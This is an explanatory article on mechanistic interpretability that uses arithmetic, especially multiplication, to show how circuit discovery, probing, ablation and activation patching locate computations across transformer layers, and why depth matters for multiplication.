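# Algorithms spread across the layers of a neural network, and how circuit discovery finds them

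## Layers, the residual stream and what it means to locate a computation

A deep neural network transforms its input in a sequence of steps called layers. Training sets the numerical weights that determine what each layer does, and nobody assigns tasks to the layers. A trained network may multiply two numbers within one layer or over several layers, in which case no single layer contains the whole algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such algorithms from trained networks, much as a programmer reverse engineers a compiled program. Part of their work is circuit discovery, the search for the pieces of a network responsible for a given computation.

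Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Arithmetic is a convenient test case because anyone can check the answer and write down candidate algorithms before examining the network. But the question "which layer does the multiplication?" is ambiguous, because researchers use "located in a layer" to mean at least three things. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer's layers connect.

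### The residual stream

A transformer splits its text into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in many models, single digits) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on it keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that work on this stream. The attention part moves information between positions: several attention heads operate side by side, and each copies something from the vectors at other positions into the vector at the current one. The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) works at one position at a time and passes the vector through a bank of simple nonlinear units, the neurons. Both parts take the stream as input and add their output to it. For a network of n layers, the stream at one position therefore ends up as

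x = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where e is the embedding, aₖ the output of layer k's attention part and mₖ the output of its MLP. A last linear map turns x into a score for every possible next token.

Partway through the network, the stream is the same sum, but with only the terms added so far, so the input to any part contains a separate term for everything that came before it. Each part reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Multiplying the write matrix of an early layer by the read matrix of a late one gives what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls "virtual weights". These connect the two layers directly, however many layers lie between them, so layer 2 can feed layer 30 without going through the 27 layers in between. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read,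 changes this connection only by a factor that varies with the input.

A layer's output also stays in the stream until some later part subtracts it, so what layer 5 writes is normally still present at layer 20. The stream is also crowded, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer network, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. Because layers add to the stream, their order matters less than the picture of a stack suggests. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) noted that two layers can act almost as parallel branches, which leaves room for cross-layer superposition, where several layers each contribute part of one feature.

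### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers its parts produce on a given input). In the sum 36 + 59, "the first number ends in 6" could be a feature, in which case the residual stream would shift along a particular direction whenever the property holds. The definition is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions and warned against committing to any of them too early.

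Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by using directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case in full, with two features on one axis. Suppose that, in an addition problem, "the first number ends in 6" adds 1 to a coordinate and "the second number ends in 9" subtracts 1. With random last digits, each property holds in one problem out of ten. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both hold, because they cancel to zero. That happens in one problem out of a hundred, such as 36 + 59. This decoder explains 89% of the variance in each feature (R² = 0.89), while the best linear decoder explains at most 50%. Whether a feature "can be read" therefore depends on which kind of decoder is allowed.

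A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and their connections that carries out a given computation; *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. One path uses the 6 and the 9 to compute that the answer ends in 5, another estimates the sum as roughly 92, and together they give 95. Calling a set of parts a circuit usually implies that they are enough to produce the behaviour, but rarely that no smaller set would be.

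### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers ablate a part of a network by removing or overwriting it to see what depends on it. For example, they might set one MLP's output to zero and count how many products the network now gets wrong. Zero is an arbitrary choice, so some researchers insert the part's average output instead. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) contrasts both methods with a third, which inserts the part's output on a different real input. The argument for this third method is that zeros and averages can push the network into states that no actual input produces.

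That third option is activation patching. Researchers run the network on 7 × 6 and save one activation, then run it on 7 × 8 with the saved activation in place of the original and check whether the answer moves from 56 towards 42. The two prompts differ only in the second digit, so any change in the output concerns that digit. But the same precision means that patching finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Here, patching would miss a part that recognises the multiplication sign, since both prompts contain one.

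The direction of copying also matters. Copying from an altered prompt into the original one ("noising") tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the answer. Copying from the original into the altered one ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back. If a part C needs both A and B, noising any of the three breaks the result, but denoising A or B alone does not restore it. If C needs only one of A and B, denoising either restores the result and noising either does no harm. Multiplication is closer to the first case, since restoring only the 7 in a run on 2 × 3 will not produce 56. Automated searches for circuits repeat such tests over a whole network and have the same limitations. This is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves "strong evidence" for cases where patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement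 circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### Three claims about one layer

Saying that a result is "in layer k" can mean that the result can be read out at layer k, that the network cannot produce the result without layer k, or that layer k computes it. A small invented network shows how much these three claims can differ.

The network has three layers and multiplies two digits, a and b, each from 1 to 9, on prompts such as 7 × 8 =. Its residual stream at the equals sign has three free coordinates, A, B and P, which all start at zero. Layer 1's attention copies the first digit into A and the second into B. Layer 2's MLP adds the product of A and B to P, and the final map reads the answer from P. One MLP can compute this product exactly because ab is a quarter of (a + b)² − (a − b)², and a weighted sum of neurons that each output max(0, input) can match a square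 at every whole number in a fixed range. Here 34 neurons are enough. Layer 3's MLP is a backup that adds ab − P to P. For 7 × 8, P already holds 56 in a normal run, so the backup adds nothing, but if layer 2 fails and adds nothing to P, the backup adds 56.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a linear probe read the product after this layer? | Largely (R² = 0.88) | Yes | Yes |
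| Does removing this layer alone break the answer? | Yes | No | No |
| Does this layer turn the digits into the product in a normal run? | No | Yes | No |

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a network's activations. After layer 1 the stream holds only copies of the digits, yet a linear probe can already account for 88% of the variance in the products with the formula 5a + 5b − 25, which gives 50 for 7 × 8. After layer 3 the probe succeeds because what layer 2 wrote is still in the stream. Ablating one layer at a time singles out layer 1, which does no multiplication, but misses the multiplication in layer 2 because the spare takes over. Such backups occur in trained networks too. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other parts restored about 70% of the effect that an ablation had removed.

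The third claim takes more work to support than the other two. It requires showing that the layer receives the digits but not their product, that it writes the product, and that changing its inputs changes what it writes in the same way it changes the product.

One of the first two claims can be true while the other is false, in trained networks as well as invented ones. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a position D, and to return the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The textbook method is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder modulo B. The networks answered 99.83% of held-out cases correctly. At the token for D, linear probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with 0.96, compared with 0.25 and 0.50 for a regression on the raw inputs. They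 then replaced what the output positions read from the D token with what those positions would have read from it in a different problem. When the other problem differed only in N or only in B, every answer stayed the same. When it differed only in D, 99.84% of answers switched to those of the other problem. The output positions therefore took only the digit position from that token, even though the quotient could be decoded there. This rules out only one route for the textbook algorithm, but a wider search also found that N, B and D moved through the network mostly separately and combined late.

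Other studies also find that information can be readable in some layers but affect the output in others. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a language model had to infer its conversation partner's expertise. This information was most readable at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on behaviour. Changes began to have an effect near layer 36. The corpus was small, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the individual figures. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches of both kinds in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from final-layer activations, which no longer affected the answer. Middle-layer activations did affect it, although probes found little of the count there.

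A probe can succeed by reading something other than a computed result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) compared prompts that were identical except for one digit and found a trace of that digit at the last prompt token in all four language models tested. An irrelevant number and a colour word also left traces. A probe for a computed value may therefore be using copies of the inputs, as it does after layer 1 of the toy network.

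### Localised, distributed, and in which units

A computation is localised if one layer performs it and distributed if it requires parts in several layers working together. In the toy network, multiplying the two digits is localised in layer 2. The whole task, from prompt to answer, is distributed because the copying and the multiplying happen in different layers. Whether a computation counts as localised or distributed therefore depends first on where we define its start and end.

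Where a computation is located also depends on the units used to describe the network. The toy multiplication happens in a single layer but is spread over 34 neurons. Researchers may instead use attention heads or features as units, and some methods produce units that span several layers. For example, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Methods that split the weights can also produce a component with parts in several layers. A computation distributed over layers may therefore be a single unit in such a description.

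One layer can also carry much of a token's influence, but not all of it. When Darade and Thorat patched the route from the D token at only its most sensitive layer, 67.63% of answers switched, compared with 99.84% when they patched it at every layer.

### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

Behavioural faithfulness is the extent to which a proposed circuit alone reproduces the network's output. Darade and Thorat measured it by switching off every attention route outside their circuit. Accuracy was still 93.40% with about a fifth of the candidate connections left. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which a description responds to interventions as the network does, and matching outputs do not guarantee it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order by different steps.

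The toy multiplier shows how an intervention can distinguish two such descriptions. A table of 81 stored products would match layer 2's output on every input. But layer 2 computes the product from the sum and difference of the two numbers, which for 7 × 8 are 15 and −1. If we change the sum to 17, the output becomes (289 − 1)/4 = 72, which is 8 × 9. The table has no sum to change, so it cannot account for this result.

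Olah's example uses a transcoder, a sparse substitute trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. The original network computed the absolute value of each input coordinate. When one data point recurred often in training, the transcoder developed a unit for that point that had no counterpart in the original. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and the example is deliberately simple. Ameisen and colleagues measured the mismatch between a full-sized, 18-layer model and their substitute for it by disturbing both in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

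One such failure matters especially for computations spread over layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit was known, that the substitute could replace a deep chain of steps with a sum of single-step computations. The outputs still matched, but the description left out the intermediate steps.

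## Why multiplication often takes more than one layer

The toy network multiplied two digits inside one MLP, so multiplication does not always need several layers. Whether one layer is enough, and how many neurons it takes, depends on the kind of neuron, the length of the numbers, how the network encodes them and the accuracy required.

### What a single neuron cannot detect

Take a neuron in the first MLP that receives both operands. Attention has copied a vector for each operand to the equals sign, so the neuron's input is a sum with one term per operand:

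z(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

The neuron outputs max(0, z), a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Each digit has its own embedding, so u and v can be any functions of the digits, and c is a constant. Could such a neuron fire, meaning that its output is above zero, exactly when the product is 6? It would have to fire for 1 × 6 and for 2 × 3. But

z(1, 6) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 6)

because each side adds up u(1), u(2), v(3), v(6) and 2c. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The neuron therefore also fires for 1 × 3 = 3 or for 2 × 6 = 12.

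Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. In their addition example, a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot represent "the sum is 5". They infer that there must be an intermediate step between copying the operands and representing a property of their sum. The argument assumes that attention copies each operand the same way regardless of the other. It no longer applies in later layers, where neurons can receive results that already combine both operands.

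The constraint applies to individual neurons, but a layer's summed output need not obey it. An MLP can hold a multiplication table with one neuron per entry. Suppose the stream has one coordinate for each possible first digit and one for each possible second digit, each equal to 1 when its digit is present and 0 otherwise. The neuron for 7 × 8 adds the coordinates for "first digit 7" and "second digit 8" and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 for 7 × 8 and 0 for the other 80 problems. If each of the 81 neurons adds its own product to the stream when it outputs 1, the layer multiplies exactly.

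A better encoding makes the layer smaller. If the embeddings supply log a and log b, every neuron can add them to get log ab. Three neurons that begin to fire at log 5, log 6 and log 7, with output weights of about 5.5, −12 and 6.5, together give 1 when the product is 6 and 0 for every other product. No single neuron detects 6, since each fires for all products above its threshold. The 9 × 9 table contains only 36 different products, so 35 such neurons and a constant can produce any function of the product.

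This makes circuits built from transcoder features harder to interpret. A transcoder feature also applies a nonlinearity to a weighted sum, so it has the same constraint. A circuit made of these features needs an intermediate step before a "product = 6" feature can appear, even if the network's MLP wrote that information in one layer. Two steps in the circuit are therefore weak evidence that the network used two layers for the computation.

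Multiplication tables soon become too large, since two-digit numbers form 8,100 pairs and four-digit numbers form 81 million. Superposition can reduce the number of neurons needed. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer MLP that approximates the AND of every pair among m features with roughly m^(2/3) neurons, far fewer than one per pair. This estimate omits logarithmic factors and describes growth for large m, so it does not give the number of neurons needed for a table with 81 entries.

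### Building a product from squares

A network can avoid tables by working with the sizes of the numbers. The identity xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²) reduces multiplication to squaring. But a network of ReLU neurons can only produce functions made of straight pieces, so it can only approximate the curve x². Joining points on the curve with N straight pieces of equal width between 0 and 1 leaves an error of up to 1/(4N²). In a single layer, each neuron adds at most one bend, so doubling the number of neurons cuts the error to about a quarter.

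Depth improves on this, as *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) shows with an explicit construction. The construction begins with f₀(x) = x as an estimate of x², which is correct at 0 and 1 and up to ¼ too high in between. Subtracting a tent-shaped function of height ¼ makes the estimate correct at ½ as well. The remaining error is at most 1/16 and has the same shape on each half, because the second derivative of x² is constant. The next correction is therefore two equal tents, the one after it four, and so on.

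One function generates all these tents. Let g(x) be 2x up to ½ and 2(1 − x) from there to 1. Feeding the output of g back into g doubles the number of tents, so applying it s times gives a sawtooth, gₛ, with 2^(s−1) teeth. After m corrections the estimate is

f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m

and its largest error is 2^(−2m−2). Each level of depth applies g once more and subtracts one correction. Yarotsky writes g with three ReLU neurons, of which two are enough while x stays between 0 and 1. In a transformer, the residual stream could hold x and the running total.

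To multiply 7 by 8 this way, we scale the digits to 0.7 and 0.8, then halve the three numbers to be squared (0.7, 0.8 and their sum) so that they stay below 1. The product of the scaled digits is 2(0.75² − 0.35² − 0.4²). (Yarotsky's proof gives the leading factor as M²/8, where M is the largest input, but the algebra gives 2M². The error affects only constants.) The table tracks the three squares and scales the result back up by 100.

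| Corrections (m) | Straight pieces | Largest error in x² | 0.75² | 0.35² | 0.4² | 7 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.625 | 0.175 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.5625 | 0.1375 | 0.175 | 50 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.5625 | 0.125 | 0.1625 | 55 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0010 | 0.5625 | 0.1234 | 0.1609 | 55.6 |
| Exact | | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.1225 | 0.16 | 56 |

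For any two digits the error in the product is at most 100/4^m, so four corrections always give the right answer after rounding.

No single level in this network does the whole multiplication. For 7 × 8, level 1 contributes 50, level 2 nothing, level 3 contributes 5 and level 4 about 0.6. For 5 × 5, level 1 contributes nothing and level 2 contributes all 25. The most important level therefore depends on the problem. Each level also reshapes the sawtooth from the level before, so deleting level 1 would spoil every later correction, even in problems where level 1 itself contributes nothing. The construction proves that such weights exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them.

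If the depth is fixed, greater accuracy requires many more neurons. Yarotsky proved that a ReLU network with h hidden layers needs at least c·ε^(−1/(2h)) neurons to approximate any smooth nonlinear function within ε, where c depends on the function and on h. (He counts the input and output as layers, so his formula has L − 2 in place of h.) This minimum exists because U neurons in h hidden layers can make at most (2U)^h straight pieces. If the permitted error shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the minimum grows a hundredfold with one hidden layer and tenfold with two. If the depth can increase, about seven more levels are enough for the same improvement.

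For two four-digit numbers, Yarotsky's construction needs 14 levels to ensure that rounding gives the exact product. It uses two neurons per level for each of three squares, or 84 neurons in total, assuming exact arithmetic. The toy network's method, which squares the sum and the difference in one layer, would need about 18,000 neurons even with a bend only at every second whole number.

A network can also compute the same squares side by side or one after another. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) computes them in sequence, so its product network is only five neurons wide but 3n layers deep, and its error shrinks exponentially in n. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) relates the error to both width and depth. For inputs between 0 and 1, a network of width 9N and depth L can approximate xy to within 6N^(−L), so three layers of 90 neurons can achieve an error of at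 most 0.006. This is only an upper bound, and it is loose at depth 1, where the error can fall as the inverse square of the width.

### Products of many numbers

The cost of accuracy comes from the straight pieces of ReLU. With a smooth activation function σ, four neurons in one layer can multiply two numbers as accurately as desired. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, combine them as

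xy ≈ [σ(x + y) + σ(−x − y) − σ(x − y) − σ(−x + y)] / (4σ″(0))

Near zero, a smooth function is approximately a constant plus a linear term plus a squared term. Here the constants and linear terms cancel, and the squared terms combine to give the product. To improve accuracy, the network scales the inputs down by some factor and the output up by the square of that factor. If σ has no curvature at zero, a bias can move the calculation to a point where σ is curved. Training cannot reach arbitrarily large output weights, but scaling by about 10 reportedly works reasonably well.

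With smooth neurons, depth begins to matter when there are many factors. Lin and colleagues proved that one hidden layer needs exactly 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers to arbitrary accuracy, whereas a deep network needs at most 4n. The deep network multiplies the numbers in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. For 32 numbers that takes 31 products of four neurons each, or 124 neurons in five layers, against 4,294,967,296 in a single layer. (The general formula gives 4 × 32 = 128, which the paper misprints as 160.)

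Their proof assumes that σ equals a power series whose coefficients up to degree n are all nonzero, and they judge a network by whether its series matches the product up to that degree. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, extended the exact count to networks judged by their largest error over a bounded range, provided the coefficients are nonzero up to degree 2n. If only the coefficient of degree n is nonzero, their lower bound on the number of neurons is 2ⁿ/n. They also showed that computing a product with repeated factors, x₁^r₁ ⋯ xₙ^rₙ, takes (r₁ + 1) ⋯ (rₙ + 1) neurons with one hidden layer, and at most the sum of (7⌈log₂ rᵢ⌉ + 4) over all the factors with a deep network.

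Most of the reduction in neurons comes from adding a second layer. To multiply 16 numbers, a single layer needs 65,536 neurons. Two layers need 80: 64 to multiply the numbers in four groups of four, and 16 to multiply the four results. Four layers of pairwise products need 60. To multiply n numbers with k hidden layers, Rolnick and Tegmark's construction needs on the order of n^((k−1)/k) · 2^(n^(1/k)) neurons. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no network of that depth can use far fewer. When they trained networks of various shapes to multiply 20 numbers, the error depended on depth and width roughly as this formula predicts.

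These exact counts don't apply to ReLU, which has no power series at its bend. The experiments gave similar results with ReLU neurons, but *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) only conjectures a corresponding lower bound. In support, it notes that if every input is +1 or −1, the product is the parity function, which shallow Boolean circuits cannot compute at a reasonable size. This support is weaker than it seems, because the product of such inputs depends only on their sum. The sum of n such inputs has n + 1 possible values, and one layer of n ReLU neurons can reproduce any function of n + 1 values. Any need for exponentially many ReLU neurons would therefore have to come from inputs that vary continuously.

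The 2ⁿ result also matters little for ordinary arithmetic problems. Multiplying two numbers is the case n = 2, where one layer needs four neurons. Multiplying two four-digit numbers digit by digit requires 16 separate products of two digits, rather than one product of 16 factors, and the network then has to add those products up, with carries.

### Layers that multiply in one step

The MLPs in many current transformers contain a multiplication. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes that modern transformers use gated linear units, which perform better than ordinary neurons for the same number of parameters. A gated unit takes two weighted sums of its input, p and q, and outputs σ(p) · q. If p reads the first operand from the stream and q reads the second, the unit already multiplies the second by a function of the first.

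Two gated units can compute the product pq exactly if their activation function σ is GELU or Swish, which *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) lists as common choices. One unit computes σ(p) · q and the other computes σ(−p) · q. Their difference is pq because σ(p) − σ(−p) = p for both functions. With Swish, this holds because σ(p) is p times a sigmoid, and the sigmoids of p and −p add up to 1. This method needs neither small inputs nor large output weights. A bilinear layer leaves out σ, so a single unit can output pq. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) shows that every output of such a layer is a sum of interactions between pairs of input features.

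The parallelogram constraint does not hold for these units, because their output is not a function of a sum with one term per operand. For a bilinear unit that outputs ab, the outputs for 1 × 6 and 2 × 3 add up to 12, while those for 1 × 3 and 2 × 6 add up to 15. The final linear map can then produce the answer without another nonlinear layer by giving the token for each number k the score 2kP − k², where P is the product in the stream. This score is highest at k = P. But this method requires the stream to hold each operand as a single, precise quantity. When a number arrives as several digit tokens, the network has to assemble that quantity first, and for long numbers even a small relative error would change the last digits of the answer.

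Ordinary neurons can also multiply in one layer by turning the task into addition, as the logarithmic encoding did for digits. Small networks learn a version of this for modular multiplication, where the answer is the remainder of the product after division by a prime p. Every prime has a number g whose powers leave every nonzero remainder. With p = 7 and g = 3, the powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The discrete logarithm of a remainder is the exponent that produces it, so 6 has logarithm 3 and 4 has logarithm 4. The product of 6 and 4 has logarithm 3 + 4 = 7, which is 1 modulo 6. The answer is therefore 3¹ = 3, which is the remainder when 24 is divided by 7.

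*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives explicit weights for a network with one hidden layer that works this way. It adapts a solution for modular addition from *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Each hidden neuron adds a cosine of the first logarithm to a cosine of the second and squares the result, which produces a term that depends on the sum of the two logarithms. The output weights compare this term with the logarithm of each possible answer. Over many neurons with random phases, everything else cancels, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Zero has no discrete logarithm, so it needs its own neuron. Networks with 500 hidden neurons, trained on half of all products modulo 97, learned similar periodic weights.

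In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found the same strategy in a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. The network was trained on 30% of the products of nonzero numbers modulo 113 and eventually got the rest right. Earlier researchers had described the embeddings of such networks as a dense mixture of all frequencies, but four frequencies stood out once Nguyen sorted the numbers by discrete logarithm. In that order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at one frequency, compared with none in the usual order. About 80% of training runs with different random seeds showed this pattern. The evidence is patterns in weights and activations, plus a derivation of how they would produce the answer. Nguyen reports no ablations to test whether the network depends on these patterns.

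The difficult part of this algorithm is converting numbers to logarithms. Nguyen's transformer does this in its embedding, which stores a separate row for each of the 112 numbers, so attention and the MLP only have to add. This is part of the reason the multiplication fits in one layer. A longer number that is split into several tokens has no row of its own in the embedding.

### What depth is needed for

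Depth is needed only when the description requires a single ordinary neuron to detect a property such as "the product is 6", because an earlier nonlinear step must then combine the operands. A wide enough layer can, as a whole, store any finite multiplication table or approximate the product of two bounded quantities to any fixed accuracy.

Depth usually changes how many neurons multiplication needs. Because a trained network has a fixed width, that number can become a hard limit. An MLP with 10,000 neurons cannot hold the 18,000 that the toy network's method needs for four-digit numbers, but 14 layers of that width have ample room for a method that uses six neurons per layer. Gated units make this limit much less of a problem when the residual stream holds the operands as precise quantities. They help less when a model reads and writes numbers digit by digit, because each carry in long multiplication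 depends on the one before it.

A network may need more layers to learn a function through training than existence proofs require to represent it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes that standard networks generalise on a modular polynomial only if its value is a function of a single sum with one term for each operand. Modular multiplication meets this condition because discrete logarithms turn products into sums, but many sums of several products do not. The paper's experiments support this hypothesis, though no proof exists. For the remaining polynomials, the paper connects ready-made networks in sequence, so that some compute the individual products and another adds the results. A wide enough single layer could store the same answers as a table, but a network that learned such a table from examples could not fill in the entries missing from its training data.

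## How a two-layer transformer multiplies four-digit numbers

Long multiplication breaks a large product into products of single digits, which one small layer can compute, and then adds these up with carries. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a two-layer transformer that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers and compared it with a network of the same size that had failed to learn the task from the same problems.

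### A running value for each digit

Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on be the digits of the first number, starting from the units, and b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on those of the second. The partial product aᵢbⱼ counts towards digit position i + j of the answer. For each position k, starting at k = 0:

sₖ = the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

vₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = vₖ mod 10

rₖ = vₖ / 10, rounded down

Here the running value vₖ determines both the answer digit cₖ and the carry rₖ to the next position. There is no carry into the units. For 12 × 34, the steps are as follows.

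| Position | Sum of partial products | Carry in | Running value | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits 8, 0 and 4, read from the bottom up, give 408.

When both numbers have four digits, the third digit of the answer depends on six of the 16 partial products and the fourth on ten, so computing the middle digits requires information from many tokens at once. Bai and colleagues call these long-range dependencies. The running value condenses them because it contains everything from the lower positions that is needed to compute the remaining digits.

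Computing the carries one after another would be awkward for a network with two layers. This network can avoid doing so because it prints its answer one digit at a time, units first, and each printed digit becomes part of the input for the next. The running value at position k equals the total of all partial products up to that position, at their full place values, minus the number printed so far, all divided by 10ᵏ. At the hundreds position of 12 × 34, the partial products total 8 + 100 + 300 = 408 and the network has printed 08, so the running value is (408 − 8)/100 = 4. Once the partial products exist, the running value is a weighted sum, which attention can compute. The formula follows from the recurrence, but Bai and colleagues did not test whether their network uses it.

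### Training with steps that disappear

The network had four attention heads in each layer, and Bai and colleagues trained it from scratch on 80,800 problems. That is about 0.1% of all possible problems, so the network could not have memorised the answers to the rest.

Bai and colleagues trained the network with implicit chain of thought. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. For 12 × 34, the chain contains 48 (12 × 4) and 360 (12 × 30). In the version that Deng, Choi and Shieber introduced in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), the model first learns to write the steps. The trainers then delete more and more of them from the beginning of the chain, until only the problem and the answer are left. Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens on each pass through the data. By the end, the network had to do inside its layers the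 work it had previously done in written steps.

Deng and colleagues had already shown that this works with GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. It solved 29% of four-digit problems after ordinary training and 100% after training with disappearing steps, which also brought it to 99% on nine-digit problems. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a model to imitate the internal states of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. GPT-2 Small solved 97% of four-digit problems with that method.

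The two-layer network answered all 1,000 test problems correctly. An identical network trained only on problems and answers ("standard fine-tuning") got about 81% of individual digits right but under 1% of whole answers. Training it for 60 passes instead of 13 made no difference, and neither did using a larger network with 12 layers and eight heads. Networks of both sizes learned the two lowest digits and the highest one early, then the third-lowest, but never the four digits from c₃ to c₆.

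This failure depends on the training conditions. The 29% that Deng and colleagues measured came from a pretrained model given ten times as many training examples. They also list a two-billion-parameter arithmetic model that reached 95% without written steps. Bai and colleagues show that adding layers did not help on their data, but this does not show that ordinary training cannot teach multiplication.

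### Collecting digits in one layer and fetching them in the next

One of the paper's example problems is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. Suppose the network has printed the 5 and the 6 and must produce the third digit from the right, c₂. It needs three partial products: a₂b₀ = 3 × 5, a₁b₁ = 3 × 1 and a₀b₂ = 1 × 0. These sum to 18. The tens position had a running value of 16, so it carries 1. Adding this to 18 gives a running value of 19, so c₂ is 9.

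The attention heads in layer 1 do part of this work at earlier positions. While the network processes the second number and the tokens after it, these heads attend to very few digits at each position, typically one from each number. The residual stream at that position then holds information about the pair. When the network predicts c₂, two heads in layer 2 attend to a few of these positions. One head reads from the positions of b₀, b₂ and c₁, and the other from those of b₃, a separator token and c₀. The table gives the pairs that Bai and colleagues list for three of these positions.

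| Position that layer 2 reads | Digit pairs that layer 1 collected there | Products in 8331 × 5015 |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ | 3 × 1 = 3; 1 × 0 = 0 |
| c₀ | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ | 3 × 5 = 15; 1 × 1 = 1 |

The pairs at b₀ and b₂ supply the sum for c₂, and those at c₀ supply what the network needs for the carry, except for the product a₀b₀, which affects c₂ only through the carries. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network may reuse copies of a₀ and b₀ from other positions, or that a weak link from a layer 2 head to a₀ may help, but they don't settle the question.

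The algorithm is therefore spread over positions as well as layers, so we have to name both to say where a step happens. Layer 1 collects a₂ and b₀ at the position of b₀, before the network has processed the rest of the second number. Ablating layer 1 only at the position where the network predicts c₂ would leave all the pairs in the table intact, because layer 1 stored them at other positions. Spreading the work over positions also saves weights, because a layer applies the same weights at every position. If layer 1 contains a mechanism for multiplying two digits, it can compute all 16 partial products with that mechanism.

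The written steps in training went row by row, multiplying the whole first number by one digit of the second, first 8331 × 5, then 8331 × 10, and so on. The attention pattern for c₂ instead gathers a column, with one digit pair from each of three rows, so the network evidently did not just learn to perform the written steps internally.

### Where the multiplication happens

A head that attends to two digits does not thereby multiply them. Its output is a weighted average of one vector for each digit:

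h(a, b) = αA(a) + (1 − α)B(b) + a small remainder

The weight α is the share of attention that goes to the first digit. If α is 0.8, the output for 7 and 8 is 0.8 times the vector for 7 plus 0.2 times the vector for 8. The set of all such sums, one for each pair of digits, is called a Minkowski sum. Bai and colleagues found its shape when they plotted the head outputs along their three directions of greatest variation. The points form one cluster for each value of one digit, and within each cluster, the values of the other digit form a smaller copy of the same arrangement. The copies match the larger arrangement because the same matrices process both digits, if we ignore the position information mixed in with them.

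The formula describes a pair of digits rather than their product, although Bai and colleagues present it as the way attention heads represent partial products. It has one term per operand, so the parallelogram constraint applies here too. As long as α stays fixed, no linear readout of h can equal the product for every pair of digits, so the multiplication must happen elsewhere.

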